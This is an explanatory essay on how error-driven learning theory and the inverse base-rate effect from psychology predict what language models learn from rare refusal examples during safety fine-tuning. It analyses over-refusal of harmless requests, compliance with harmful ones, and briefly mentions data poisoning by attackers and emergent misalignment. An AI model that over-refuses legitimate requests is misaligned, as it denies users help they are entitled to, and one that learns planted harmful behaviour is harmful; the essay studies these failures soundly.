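# What error-driven learning predicts about rare categories in safety fine-tuning data

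## The question and the ideas it needs

In safety fine-tuning, developers train a language model to decline harmful requests while still helping with everything else. The examples that teach it to decline usually make up a small part of the training data, and it isn't obvious what a model will learn from them. It might refuse too much, or it might refuse only requests that are nearly identical to those examples. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people for decades. Some of their theories rest on error-driven learning, in which each update is proportional to the gap between the prediction and the correct answer. Language models train by a rule of the same kind, which raises the question of what those theories predict for them.

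A dataset of 1,000 examples might contain 990 ordinary requests (for a recipe, a summary, or a fix to a broken spreadsheet formula) with helpful answers, and 10 harmful requests with refusals. One of the ten might be "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house", a prompt that Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used to train refusals in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. The harmful requests are the rare category, meaning a kind of example that makes up a small share of the training data. A category's base rate is how often it occurs in the training data overall, whatever features the examples have. Here, harmful requests have a base rate of 1%.

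Suppose the trained model then receives three requests that were not in the data. In the first, a programmer asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this example of a harmless request that contains an alarming word. In the second, someone writes that the neighbours are away until Sunday and asks for the quietest way to open their back door. This request is alarming even though none of its individual words are. In the third, someone wants a title for a talk about bees. The model should help with the first and third requests and refuse the second.

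Over-generalization means applying the rare category's response to inputs that do not call for it, as when the model refuses the Python question or, in a severe case, the one about bees. Under-generalization means failing to apply that response to new inputs that do call for it, as when the model explains how to open the back door. A model can make both errors at once. Suppose it has learned something like a keyword rule: refuse if the request contains "kill", "bomb" or "breaking into". It would then refuse the Python question and still explain how to open the back door. If all ten harmful requests contain at least one of those words and no other requests do, the rule also fits the training data perfectly.

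Real models can show the same combination. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on ordinary instructions and refusals. One version fully answered only 39% of the harmless prompts in the XSTest test set, which resemble harmful ones. It also complied with about a quarter of the harmful requests in HarmBench. If that model were more cautious about every request, it would comply with fewer harmful requests but also answer fewer harmless ones. To reduce both errors, the model has to respond to a different feature of the request.

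### Refusals, and how to count them

A refusal is a response in which the model declines, partly or completely, to do what the user asked. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes requests the model refuses because it *cannot* fulfill them, for example because the question has no answer or the model lacks the ability, from those it refuses because it *should not* fulfill them. Safety fine-tuning mostly concerns the second kind. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, usually one that resembles a harmful one. If the rare response is a refusal, over-generalizing it produces over-refusal. Kim and Kim, who call this false refusal, contrast the harmful request "How do I blow up a house?" with the harmless "How do I blow up a balloon?"

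Because the two errors can occur together, researchers need to measure them separately. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a refusal rate for each group. An automatic judge also labels refusal and harm separately, because a model that doesn't refuse may ramble or change the subject instead of complying. When a base model (one without instruction training) did not refuse an unsafe prompt, the judge labeled only 62% of the responses harmful.

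Leading developers also track both errors. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very rarely refused benign prompts in several areas of policy and user wellbeing, but it found some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. In July it reported that Opus 5 responded harmlessly to a high share of single harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. By Anthropic's own tests, the strongest models seldom over-refuse in the crude way. Smaller models that researchers fine-tune themselves do so much more readily.

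A single accuracy figure would hide all of this. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, imagine a pie company that wants to find the 100 tweets about its pies among a million. A classifier that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate and finds none of them. Likewise, if 990 of every 1,000 requests are harmless and 10 are harmful, a model that never refuses gives the right kind of response 99% of the time. A model that refuses 8 of the 10 harmful requests and wrongly refuses 20 of the 990 harmless ones is less accurate, at 97.8%, though most people would call it safer. Two other measures show the difference. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses (80% here), and under-generalization lowers it. Precision is the share of refusals that fall on harmful requests (8 out of 28, or 29%), and over-generalization lowers it.

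### What a training step does

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a huge body of text, but that doesn't yet make it an assistant. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, a pretrained model asked for the capital of France may well continue with more questions about capitals. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset pairs prompts with the responses developers want. Developers usually compute the training error only on the response tokens, so the model learns to produce the responses and not the prompts.

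Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is, called a loss, which is usually cross-entropy. At each position of the response, cross-entropy equals −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token in the training example. If *p* was 0.98, the loss is about 0.02, and if *p* was 0.02, the loss is about 3.9. The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss rises or falls as each adjustable number (weight) in the model increases. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

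For cross-entropy the gradient has a very simple form. In standard fine-tuning the target is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for every other token, and Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, write the gradient on each logit as predicted probability minus target. A training step goes against the gradient, so the push on each logit is

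target − predicted probability.

The demonstrated token goes up by the probability it lacked, and every other token goes down in proportion to the probability it already had. *KLOD* (2026) derives the same result.

Suppose that before training on the 1,000 examples, the model gives a 2% chance to opening with "Sorry", whatever the request, and that all ten refusals open that way. (Real models are messier, but this keeps the arithmetic simple.) On a harmful example the target for "Sorry" is 1, so the push is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, upward. On an ordinary example the target is 0, so the push is −0.02. One refusal therefore offsets 49 ordinary answers, but the data contain 99 ordinary answers for each refusal. With the probability held at 2%, the pushes over the whole dataset total 9.8 up and 19.8 down, so "Sorry" becomes less likely. A model that couldn't use any information in the request would settle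 at the base rate of refusals, 1%, where the pushes balance because 10 × 0.99 equals 990 × 0.01.

A model's output also depends on the request. Jurafsky and Martin introduce the gradient with logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features of its input. The gradient for each weight is the error multiplied by the feature's value, so a weight doesn't change when its feature is absent (value 0). A cue is a feature that can become linked to an outcome, such as a symptom, a word or a prompt format. If "kill" occurs in some of the ten harmful requests and in none of the 990 ordinary ones, the harmful requests can only raise its weight for refusing, and the ordinary ones leave it unchanged. A large language model differs from logistic regression because nobody lists its features in advance, and a single example can change weights that many unrelated requests also use. But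 the logistic case still illustrates the difficulty. Many features distinguish the ten from the 990, including the alarming words, the topic, the phrasing and the actual intent to do harm, and the error alone does not determine which of them should become linked to refusing.

Training normally averages the gradient over a batch of examples and takes one step per batch. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Bianchi and colleagues trained for four epochs with batches of 128. With those settings, the example dataset would give about eight steps per epoch. A batch would hold 1.3 harmful requests on average, and about a quarter of the full batches would hold none. The model would train on each refusal four times. Many researchers, including Bianchi and colleagues, also use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

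### Where rare examples come from

Some developers deliberately add safety examples to general training data. Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000, most of them refusals, to 20,000 general instructions, so safety examples made up between 0.5% and 9% of the data. Harmful requests are more common in some safety datasets. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes one with two benign examples for each harmful one, so harmful requests make up a third of the data. It is hard to tell what mix commercial models are trained on because, as von Recum and colleagues point out, developers keep most of these datasets private.

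Other rare examples get in by accident. A developer who collects conversations with an existing chatbot also collects its refusals. Bianchi and colleagues give the example of ShareGPT, a large set of user chats with ChatGPT, which passes some of ChatGPT's guardrails on to any model trained on it. Collected conversations can also contain harmful material. Von Recum and colleagues describe ToxicChat, a set of 10,166 real conversations with a chatbot, of which human annotators marked 7.1% as toxic. Training on unfiltered logs like these could teach a model to answer requests that it should refuse. An attacker can also plant harmful examples deliberately, which is known as data poisoning, and would prefer to plant only a few because a small number is easier to hide.

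A developer may want rare examples to have different effects depending on what they contain, even though the training procedure is the same. Ideally, ten refusals would teach the model to refuse harmful requests of every kind, while ten harmful answers that slipped past a filter would have no effect.

### Two intuitions

One intuition is that the ordinary examples outweigh the rare ones. Ten refusals in a thousand examples are 1% of the data, but their share of the training signal may be much smaller, because standard fine-tuning weights every response token equally and refusals tend to be short. If a refusal is 12 tokens long and a helpful answer is 200, the ten refusals supply 120 of about 198,000 tokens, or 0.06%. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) describes a similar imbalance within individual training examples. In a legal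 dataset, citations took up 81% of the weight in the loss, while the answers the model was supposed to learn took up 5%. On this view, the risk is under-generalization. The model would learn little from the ten refusals, perhaps only to refuse those exact requests, and a few stray harmful answers would do little damage.

One might also expect the opposite, that a model learns rare examples too strongly. Tokens with the same weight in the loss can have very different errors, because an unexpected response produces a large error and a familiar one produces almost none. Refusals are also unusually uniform. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examines 144 bare refusals (ones that give no reason) from OpenAI's older model GPT-4o and finds 72% of them identical, although newer models vary their wording more. Training on ten copies of the same refusal pushes the model in the same direction each time.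 Some dataset builders try to counter this. For example, *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* draws its refusals from 20 templates so that the model doesn't overfit to one.

Training on refusals can also teach the model to associate harmless phrases with refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) considers a request for help in making a fake testimonial video. The request is harmful, but it contains the harmless phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video", and training links both to refusal. Plenty of the 990 ordinary requests probably contain "Can you help me", and their helpful answers weaken that link. But if none of them mentions a video, nothing in the data corrects the link for "create a video", and the model may over-generalize by refusing harmless requests that contain it.

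These two intuitions don't strictly contradict each other, because ten examples can supply a tiny part of the total training signal and still supply all of the signal about one cue. But they lead to different predictions about the Python question and the back door, and each has some support. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of harmful example produces broad harmful behaviour, looks like learning too strongly, but in the basic experiments the harmful examples are the whole fine-tuning dataset and so are not rare. A closer parallel is the inverse base-rate effect, in which people who see a symptom of a common disease together with a symptom of a rare one tend to diagnose the rare disease, despite the base rate.

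## The medical diagnosis experiment in which people favour the rare disease

Medin and Edelson published the standard version of the experiment in 1988, although Binder and Estes had reported a similar effect in 1966. The participant plays a doctor. On each training trial, the participant sees a patient with two symptoms, picks one of several invented diseases, and is told the correct diagnosis. Suppose stomach pain with hair loss always means coralgia, stomach pain with impaired hearing always means buragamo, and coralgia patients appear three times as often. Stomach pain is the shared cue (A), which doesn't distinguish the diseases because it occurs with both. Hair loss is the common cue (B) and impaired hearing is the rare cue (C), and each perfectly predicts its disease. Medin and Edelson trained people on three such sets at once, with nine symptoms and six diseases in all.

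After training, participants get no feedback and see symptoms alone or in new combinations. The most important test patient has hair loss and impaired hearing (BC), a pair that no training patient had. The two symptoms predict different diseases equally reliably, so the usual argument is that the base rate should decide between them, which favours coralgia three to one.

That argument is incomplete, because 75 coralgia patients without impaired hearing are stronger evidence that the two don't go together than 25 buragamo patients without hair loss are for the other pair. One standard way to estimate such chances is to add two imaginary patients to each group, one with the symptom and one without. The chance of impaired hearing in coralgia is then 1 in 77, and the chance of hair loss in buragamo is 1 in 27. If symptoms occur independently within each disease, the probability of coralgia is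 only 52%, so an even split is also defensible. But neither calculation favours buragamo, which is the answer people tend to choose.

*Mirroring the Inverse Base-Rate Effect* (Juslin, Wennerholm and Winman, 1999) repeated the experiment closely, with 168 training patients. *Attention, predictive learning, and the inverse base-rate effect* (Wills, Lavric and colleagues) used abstract shapes, described as cells in a blood sample, and made the common disease only twice as frequent as the rare one. The table gives the share of answers that named the common disease.

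| Test item | Juslin and colleagues (3:1, 40 people) | Wills and colleagues (2:1, 16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 67% | 69% |
| B alone | most | 88% |
| C alone | few | 33% |
| B and C | 41% | 36% |
| A, B and C | 62% | not tested |

People learn the base rates. When they see only the shared symptom, they name the common disease about two thirds of the time. For BC, they moderately favour the rare disease. This preference was too small to distinguish from an even split in Juslin and colleagues' 3:1 group, but it was reliable in their 7:1 group, which named the common disease 38% of the time, and in their pooled data. Answers for the three-symptom patient, ABC, are less predictable. In a follow-up with four times as much training, the share naming the common disease fell to 46%.

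These averages also hide a lot of variation between people. *The Inverse Base-Rate Effect*, a talk by Wills on sixty years of this research, describes a sample of more than 300 people who answered A, B, C and BC many times each. The most frequent pattern was the textbook one (common for A and B, rare for C and BC), but only about a third of participants showed it, and there were 90 distinct patterns. Johansen and colleagues found in 2007 that when people instead read a short prose summary of the same cases and frequencies, they typically choose the common disease. People evidently know how to use a base rate, but something about seeing the cases one at a time leads them away from it.

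### Why the shared symptom matters

In the most informative control, the common and rare diseases shared no cue. Wills and colleagues trained the same 16 people on a second set of shapes, in which F and D together meant the common disease and G and E together meant the rare one. D appeared as often as B, and E as often as C, so the only important difference was that the pairs shared no shape. When D and E then appeared together, 95% of answers named the common disease, compared with 36% when B and C appeared together.

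One explanation is that A leads participants to make mistakes. A participant who has seen many AB patients expects the common disease whenever A is present. They therefore misdiagnose the first few AC patients, and C distinguishes those patients from the earlier AB patients. GE patients don't prompt the same mistake, because neither G nor E has ever suggested the common disease. The participant learns which disease GE indicates, but more slowly than for FD because GE comes up less often.

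The control result isn't always this clear. *Neural correlates of the inverse base rate effect* (Inkster, Milton and colleagues, 2021) used the same design inside a brain scanner, and Wills reports 65% rare answers for BC and 56% for DE in that study. The difference is in the expected direction, but people still favoured the rare disease in the control. Other researchers, including Medin and Edelson, have found that people follow base rates when there is no shared cue, so the 56% may be an outlier, but it is still a reason not to treat the control as all-or-nothing.

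The version with a shared cue is the relevant one for safety data, because phrases such as "Can you help me" occur in both harmful and harmless requests.

### Training the common pair first

In the standard experiment, AB is more frequent than AC, so people learn it earlier. Kruschke (2009), in *Highlighting*, separated frequency from order of learning. When people learn AB before they see AC, they link A to the early outcome but choose the late outcome for BC. He calls this effect highlighting.

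His participants learned which key to press for a pair of words. For example, the key might be F for "ocean" (A) and "arrow" (B), but J for "ocean" and "tulip" (C). In the first phase they saw only AB pairs. AC pairs were then added at a third of the frequency of AB, and in the last phase AC was three times as frequent as AB. Each person saw each pair 50 times in total, so neither outcome was rare overall. When shown A alone, the 64 people who learned the pairs well enough chose the early outcome (the key for AB) 64% of the time and the late one (the key for AC) 26% of the time. For BC the preference reversed, with 58% late and 35% early. For ABC their choices were almost evenly split, with 44% early and 46% late. The remaining answers were keys that belonged to a second set of words.

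Training ended with a run in which AC was more frequent, and Kruschke acknowledges that this could have biased answers toward the late outcome. But a general bias can't explain why people still favoured the early outcome when shown A alone. The test phase also included further training at equal rates.

Kruschke concludes that unequal base rates produce the inverse base-rate effect by causing people to learn the common category first. Medin and Bettger's 1991 experiments fit this account. They changed the base rates partway through training, and the effect still appeared as long as one category had been more frequent at the start. If Kruschke is right, what a model had learned before fine-tuning would matter as well as the share of refusals in the fine-tuning data. A model that already answers everything helpfully is in roughly the position of someone who has finished the AB phase, even if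 refusals make up half of the new data.

### Where people look, and what they learn next

Kruschke explains both effects by attention. Attending to A on an AC trial brings the wrong answer to mind, so people shift their attention from A to C. This lets them learn quickly what C means without disrupting what they know about AB. When B and C later appear together, C still draws more attention, so people choose the disease they associate with it.

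Eye tracking supports the first half of this. Don, Beesley and Livesey (2019) found that on AC trials people looked at C for longer than at A, both before answering and while reading the feedback. They also looked at C on AC trials more than at B on AB trials. The second half has weaker support. In a highlighting experiment, Kruschke, Kappenman and Hetrick (2005) found that people looked at C for longer than at B when the two appeared together, and that people with larger gaze differences tended to have stronger preferences. But Dome and Wills (2026), in *Errorless Irrationality*, point out that people in Don and colleagues' study looked about equally at B and C on the BC test trials, where extra attention to C is supposed to produce the preference for the rare disease.

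Wills and colleagues looked at the brain's electrical activity for a more direct sign of attention than gaze. After training, they showed people B and C one at a time and compared the responses. About 270 to 320 milliseconds after a shape appeared, C produced a more negative signal than B at the back of the head and a more positive one at the front. Earlier research had linked this pattern to attention to features such as shape and colour. The control shapes E and D, which differed in frequency by the same amount, produced no such difference. The evidence is thin because the study had only 16 people and the C–B difference was only just significantly larger than the E–D difference (p = 0.046).

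Inkster and colleagues later found a similar asymmetry with brain imaging in 25 people. They focused on regions that other studies had linked to prediction error, including the striatum and the anterior cingulate, and found more activity there for C than for B. They caution that this activity could reflect the calculation of an error, surprise, or a lasting change in attention that earlier errors caused.

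If people have learned to attend to C, this should affect what they learn afterwards. Don and Livesey (2021) paired old common cues (B) and old rare cues (C) together with a new outcome, and people learned to associate the rare cues with it more strongly. This advantage was smaller when the original training was longer. Kruschke describes the opposite case, in which people had to ignore old cues that had become irrelevant, and found C harder to ignore than B.

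People's accuracy on single symptoms doesn't fit easily with all of this. In the experiment by Wills and colleagues, people were right about B alone 88% of the time but about C alone only 67% of the time. In the imaging study the figures were 92% and 85%. On the simplest view of learning, each symptom has a link of some strength to its disease, and the stronger link determines the diagnosis. B's link looks stronger here, so people shown B and C together should choose the common disease, but they favour the rare one.

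Wills and colleagues reply that cues compete for attention, so attention can favour C only when another cue is present. When a cue appears alone, the answer depends on how well the person knows it. On this view the awkward result even helps, because C drew the stronger attention signal although people knew it less well, which rules out the idea that people merely attend to whatever they know best. A general bias toward the common disease may also contribute, since an unsure participant who guesses "common" will be right about B and wrong about C. Kruschke's equal-frequency experiment is consistent with this explanation. When the base rates were equal, the gap disappeared, and people were right about B 86% of the time and about C 88% of the time.

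### Other explanations

People don't seem to favour the rare disease just because it is memorable. If they overestimated its chances because it came to mind easily, they should also favour it when they see A alone, but they then favour the common disease. The control also rules out the novelty of symptom C, which people have seen less often than B, about as well as one experiment can. E was exactly as unfamiliar as C, and people didn't favour its disease.

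Juslin and colleagues proposed that people reason by elimination. In their example, a friend's new pet, George, is either a goldfish or a Psittaciformes (a parrot). Someone who knows what a goldfish is but has never heard of Psittaciformes learns that George can fly, and concludes that he must be a Psittaciformes because he can't be a goldfish. In the diagnosis task, people learn the AB rule well and may not remember the AC rule. They apply the AB rule to a patient with only A, or with all three symptoms, because those cases are close enough to it. A patient with B and C is too different, so they rule out the common disease and guess among the diseases they know less well, which are mostly rare.

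This account predicts that a new symptom should also lead people to the rare disease, and it did so weakly. People named the common disease in 45% of their answers to a new symptom in the 3:1 group, and in 40% in the long-training follow-up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%, but the pooled data did. A thesis in the same tradition, *The Role of High-Level Reasoning and Rule-Based Representations in the Inverse Base-Rate Effect*, reports seven confirmed predictions of eliminative inference and argues that attention shifts cannot explain any of them.

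There are several problems with elimination as the main explanation:

- It works equally well without a shared cue. DE is as unlike the FD rule as BC is unlike the AB rule, so people should eliminate the common disease there too, and in the experiment by Wills and colleagues they almost never did.
- It needs the rare rule to be poorly known. Kruschke's participants were 92% correct on AB and 94% correct on AC during the test phase, and they still preferred the late outcome for BC.
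- Don and Livesey (2017) paired A with a brand-new symptom. This patient departs from the AB rule by as many symptoms as BC does, but people chose the common disease.

The effect also doesn't seem to depend on careful reasoning during the test. Lamberts and Kent (2007) made people answer within 500 or even 300 milliseconds, or count backward in threes while they answered. People still preferred the rare disease, though somewhat less strongly under time pressure. The effect may, however, depend on effort during learning. Wills reports that people who had to hold digits in memory through both training and test showed no preference on BC trials, choosing the rare disease 50% of the time, compared with 65% in a control group. Together, the two results suggest that the preference forms mainly during training, although they come from different experiments with different tasks.

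O'Bryan, Worthy, Livesey and Davis (2018) kept the idea that dissimilarity matters but dropped the explicit rules. On their account, people compare a new patient with the cases they remember and move away from a disease when the patient looks unlike its typical case. BC lacks A, so it looks unlike the familiar AB patients. They tested this using faces, scenes and objects as cues, because each produces recognisable activity in a known part of the visual brain. When people chose the rare disease for BC, the activity matched B more than C, the opposite of what one would expect if attention to C drove the choice.

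The brain result would be strong evidence if the participants had shown the inverse base-rate effect. But Inkster and colleagues reanalysed the raw data and obtained a Bayes factor of 0.27, which means that the data were nearly four times as likely if there was no overall preference for the rare outcome as if there was one. The brain result could still be right about the trials on which people chose the rare outcome, but the group was split almost evenly, so many of those choices may have been guesses. Dissimilarity and elimination probably both contribute to some people's answers, but neither explains why removing the shared symptom makes so much difference.

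### The effect without feedback

Every account based on correcting mistakes assumes that people make mistakes during training and find out about them. Earlier work had already cast some doubt on whether feedback was needed. Kruschke describes an unpublished study from 2001 in which people browsed 20 web pages about whitewater rafts, without predicting anything, and afterwards showed highlighting in their judgements of new rafts. In the 2007 work by Johansen and colleagues, people who read a single page listing 12 cases also preferred the rare disease for BC. Their pilot experiment, which presented patients one at a time without feedback, had only 16 participants, too few for a firm conclusion.

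In Dome and Wills's first experiment, people read sentences such as "John has fever and rash, which belongs to disease Z" and pressed the space bar when they were ready for the next one. They made no diagnosis and received no feedback. Each block contained six common patients and two rare ones. After two blocks, people could take the test or continue for up to five blocks in total, so a participant might see only four rare patients. In the test they judged each item 20 times, again without feedback.

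The analysis included 125 of the 169 people recruited. They chose the common disease for A alone 68% of the time and the rare disease for BC 67% of the time. The 95% interval for the BC figure was 62% to 72%, well above an even split. Experiments with feedback produced about the same percentages.

Dome and Wills noted, though, that people know diseases cause symptoms. Someone who reads "John has fever and rash" may still silently predict the disease before the end of the sentence, and then find that the prediction was wrong.

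In their second experiment, which had no diseases, people memorised arrangements of three black geometric shapes, whose positions changed from trial to trial. The common arrangement was A, B and X, and the rare one was A, C and Y. X and Y took the place of the disease names, but nothing marked them as answers. Each block had 18 common and 6 rare arrangements. At test, people saw an incomplete arrangement and chose X or Y to complete it. When shown A alone, they chose X, the common shape, 78% of the time. When shown B and C together, they chose Y, the rare shape, 73% of the time, with an interval from 67% to 79%.

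Only 86 of the 171 people recruited entered this second analysis. Dome and Wills excluded anyone who scored below 75% on the training items during the test, to match the level of learning in experiments with feedback. That rule is reasonable, but it may have raised the 73% somewhat. A person who gave the common answer every time would have scored 50% on the training items and been excluded, and would also have given the common answer to BC. The exclusions are less likely to have produced the whole effect.

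A larger gap is that neither experiment included pairs without a shared cue. Dome and Wills list the shared cue among the conditions the effect needs, but the evidence for this comes from experiments with feedback. The answers to A alone are evidence against a general preference for the rare outcome. But without the DE control, the unfamiliarity of C or elimination could still explain the BC choices in these two experiments.

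The second experiment supplied no labels, so its results show that people don't need anyone to correct them. This is a problem for models that can learn only from the difference between a predicted label and a supplied one. People may still learn from errors they generate themselves. For example, a person who has often seen a triangle and a circle with a square may expect the square on seeing the triangle, and notice when it is missing. Dome and Wills explain their data with a model, OSCAR, that learns by correcting errors in its own reconstruction of each pattern, so "errorless" in their title means without an error signal from outside. The gaze and brain recordings can't show whether people generate such errors internally, because those experiments all gave feedback.

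Supervised fine-tuning resembles the first of these experiments more than it resembles Medin and Edelson's, since the model receives finished examples and nobody marks its answers right or wrong. But even without this feedback, prediction error drives every update. For the sentence about John, the error would be the probability that the model failed to assign to "Z". Dome and Wills could only suspect that their participants were making silent predictions, but anyone running the training can measure a language model's predictions directly.

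## Two error-driven models that disagree about the same data

Prediction error alone doesn't make a learner favour the rare disease. The delta rule, which changes the weight of every cue present by a fixed step times the error, learns the medical cases but never produces people's pattern of answers. Models that also shift attention in response to errors do produce it. After training, both kinds of model diagnose every training patient correctly, but they give different diagnoses for the patient with hair loss and impaired hearing. They would differ in the same way on some requests to a language model.

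### The delta rule with a shared cue

Rescorla and Wagner proposed their version of the delta rule in 1972 to explain animal conditioning. In their rule, all the cues present contribute to a single prediction, so they compete. If a light already predicts food, an animal learns little about a tone added later, because the light leaves almost no error to learn from. Psychologists call this blocking. A rule that only counts how often two things occur together can't produce blocking, as Qiao notes in *Attention as Conditioning* (2025).

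Suppose the step is 0.2, all weights start at zero, and the learner sees three common patients (AB) followed by a rare one (AC). Each disease has its own weights. The target is 1 for the disease the patient has and 0 for the other.

| After this patient | Weights for the common disease (A, B, C) | Weights for the rare disease (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.20, 0.20, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| AB | 0.32, 0.32, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
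| AB | 0.39, 0.39, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| AC | 0.31, 0.39, −0.08 | 0.20, 0, 0.20 |

The first error is 1, so A and B each gain 0.2. Together they now predict the common disease with a strength of 0.4, leaving an error of 0.6, so each gains another 0.12. When the rare patient arrives, A predicts the common disease with a strength of 0.39. This prediction is wrong, so A and C both lose weight for the common disease and gain weight for the rare one.

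If the learner now sees B and C together, it adds 0.39 and −0.08 to get 0.31 for the common disease, and 0 and 0.20 to get 0.20 for the rare one. If it sees A alone, it gets exactly the same two numbers. This will always happen. Every patient has A and exactly one of B and C, so whenever the weight of B or C changes, the weight of A changes by the same amount. Starting from zero, this means that at every moment

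w_A = w_B + w_C.

The left side is the response to A, and the right side is the response to BC. A delta-rule learner must therefore give the same answer to both, however long it trains and in whatever order the patients arrive. People name the common disease for A and lean toward the rare one for BC, so the model can't match their responses at any point in training.

This derivation is original, but its conclusion agrees with published work. Kruschke explains that the Rescorla–Wagner model ends up with symmetric weights after enough training, whereas people's asymmetry persists. He also cites another proof, by Markman (1989).

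### Where the weights settle

With squared error, as in the table, training stops when every error is zero. For the common disease, this requires w_A + w_B = 1 and w_A + w_C = 0. Combined with the identity, these equations give A a weight of 1/3, B a weight of 2/3 and C a weight of −1/3. The weights for the rare disease are the same with B and C exchanged. BC and A therefore each score 1/3 for both diseases, so the model predicts a tie in both cases. The base rate affects the path of training but not the final weights.

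Language models train with cross-entropy, and under that loss the base rate does affect the final weights. In the two-outcome case, logistic regression, the weights add up to the log-odds of the common disease. The errors shrink without ever reaching zero. If common patients are r times as frequent as rare ones, A's weight stops moving only when the error on each AB patient is 1/r of the error on each AC patient. Small errors shrink exponentially as the log-odds for the correct answer grow, so those log-odds must be larger for AB than for AC by ln r. They are w_A + w_B for AB and −(w_A + w_C) for AC, a difference of 2w_A + w_B + w_C. Because of the identity w_B + w_C = w_A, this difference equals 3w_A. Both w_A and the response to BC therefore settle at (ln r)/3.

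| Test item | Log-odds of the common outcome | At 3:1 | At 99:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | (ln r)/3 | 59% | 82% |
| B and C | (ln r)/3 | 59% | 82% |
| A, B and C | 2(ln r)/3 | 68% | 96% |
| D and E (no shared cue) | (ln r)/2 | 63% | 91% |

The lean toward the common outcome is slightly larger earlier in training. At 3:1 it peaks at about 62%, then falls to 59%. It never becomes a lean toward the rare outcome as long as the mix stays steady and the steps are small. If A's weight fell to zero, AB and AC patients would have equal errors, and the more numerous AB patients would push the weight up again.

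The identity still holds in several more complicated cases. Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same proportion at each step, so it shrinks both sides equally. A bias weight acts as a cue that is always present, so it adds the same amount to the response to A and to BC. If the categories share ten cues instead of one, each shared weight still equals w_B + w_C, so BC favors the same outcome as the shared cues together, but less strongly. With ten shared cues at 99:1, the probability of the common outcome for BC would be 55% instead of 82%.

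### Unequal steps and absent cues

Other changes do break the link between A and BC, such as a larger step for the rare cue. If C's weight moves twice as far as the others for the same error, squared-error training still fits both kinds of patient perfectly. But A scores 0.4 for the common disease and 0.2 for the rare one, while BC scores 0.2 for the common disease and 0.6 for the rare one. People also favor the common disease for A and the rare one for BC, and the model produces this pattern without any attention shift during training.

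There is some evidence that salience works this way in people. Kruschke describes an experiment by Bohil, Markman and Maddox in which both diseases were equally frequent, but one distinctive symptom was much more noticeable than the other. This difference alone produced a preference like the inverse base-rate effect. Shanks proposed in 1992 that a cue's salience is automatically in inverse proportion to how often it occurs. According to Kruschke, that model fails on closely related findings, and it probably could not easily explain his equal-frequency experiment, where the cue that is rare at first later becomes the frequent one.

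Unequal steps are normal in a neural network. Features differ in magnitude, and a feature about 1.4 times as large as the others has the same effect as a doubled step, because its size scales both the prediction and the update. The optimiser Adam, which most language-model training uses, also sets the step for each weight separately. A pretrained network also starts with nonzero weights. If w_A and w_B + w_C differ before fine-tuning, ordinary gradient steps preserve that difference exactly, so a model in which "kill" already favours refusing would keep that initial advantage.

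Markman suggested a different repair, coding an absent cue as −1 instead of 0. On an AB trial, C then counts as −1, so its weight moves in the opposite direction to B's, and w_B and w_C always sum to zero. A alone therefore produces a response of w_A, and BC, where A is absent, produces the opposite response, −w_A. With logistic loss at 3:1, the model would predict the common disease 63% of the time for A and the rare disease 63% of the time for BC, which is close to what people do.

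The repair fails if the model also has a bias weight, because the bias and the absent A then cancel each other for BC and the preference disappears. Kruschke also objects that some models of this type don't specify how a learner comes to expect the missing cue, and that they have trouble when overall frequencies are equal. But the idea can't be ruled out for neural networks, because their internal features needn't be zero when the corresponding word is missing.

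### Models that move attention

Kruschke's ADIT and its successor EXIT keep the delta rule and add an attention gate to each cue. *Models of Attentional Learning* (Kruschke, 2009) describes the gate as a multiplier, so a cue with no attention contributes nothing to the prediction. When a patient appears, the model makes a prediction from the attended cues, then receives the correct diagnosis and computes the error. Attention first shifts away from cues that contributed to the error and toward cues that reduce it, and then the weights from the attended cues to the diseases change.

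EXIT also learns the new allocation of attention separately for each combination of cues. It can learn to ignore A when C is present but to keep some attention on A when B is present. ADIT shifts attention in the same way but doesn't store the shift.

Patients with the common disease appear more often, so the model learns AB first. Suppose this leaves A and B each with a strength of 0.5 for the common disease. When an AC patient appears, A contributes 0.5 to the wrong answer, so the model shifts attention from A to C. In the extreme case, where all the attention shifts, A's weights don't change and C becomes the only predictor of the rare disease, so its strength for that disease grows to 1.

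A alone then gives the common disease, 0.5 to 0, and B and C together give the rare one, 1 to 0.5. The identity no longer holds, because C gained a strength of 1 for the rare disease and A gained nothing. A, B and C together give a tie, 1 to 1, which matches people's unreliable answers to that patient reasonably well.

This example is much simpler than EXIT. It makes C alone a stronger predictor than B alone, but in several experiments people are less accurate on C than on B. A general bias toward the common disease may explain this in people, and adding one to the model would reduce the mismatch.

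Blocking is a separate reason to consider attention. In a 2005 experiment by Kruschke, Kappenman and Hetrick, people who showed stronger blocking also tended to prefer the late-learned outcome for BC more strongly. When the researchers varied how readily attention shifts in the model, the two effects grew or shrank together, but varying the ordinary learning rate didn't reproduce the correlation. The delta rule explains blocking well, but not why blocking should correlate with an effect that the rule can't produce.

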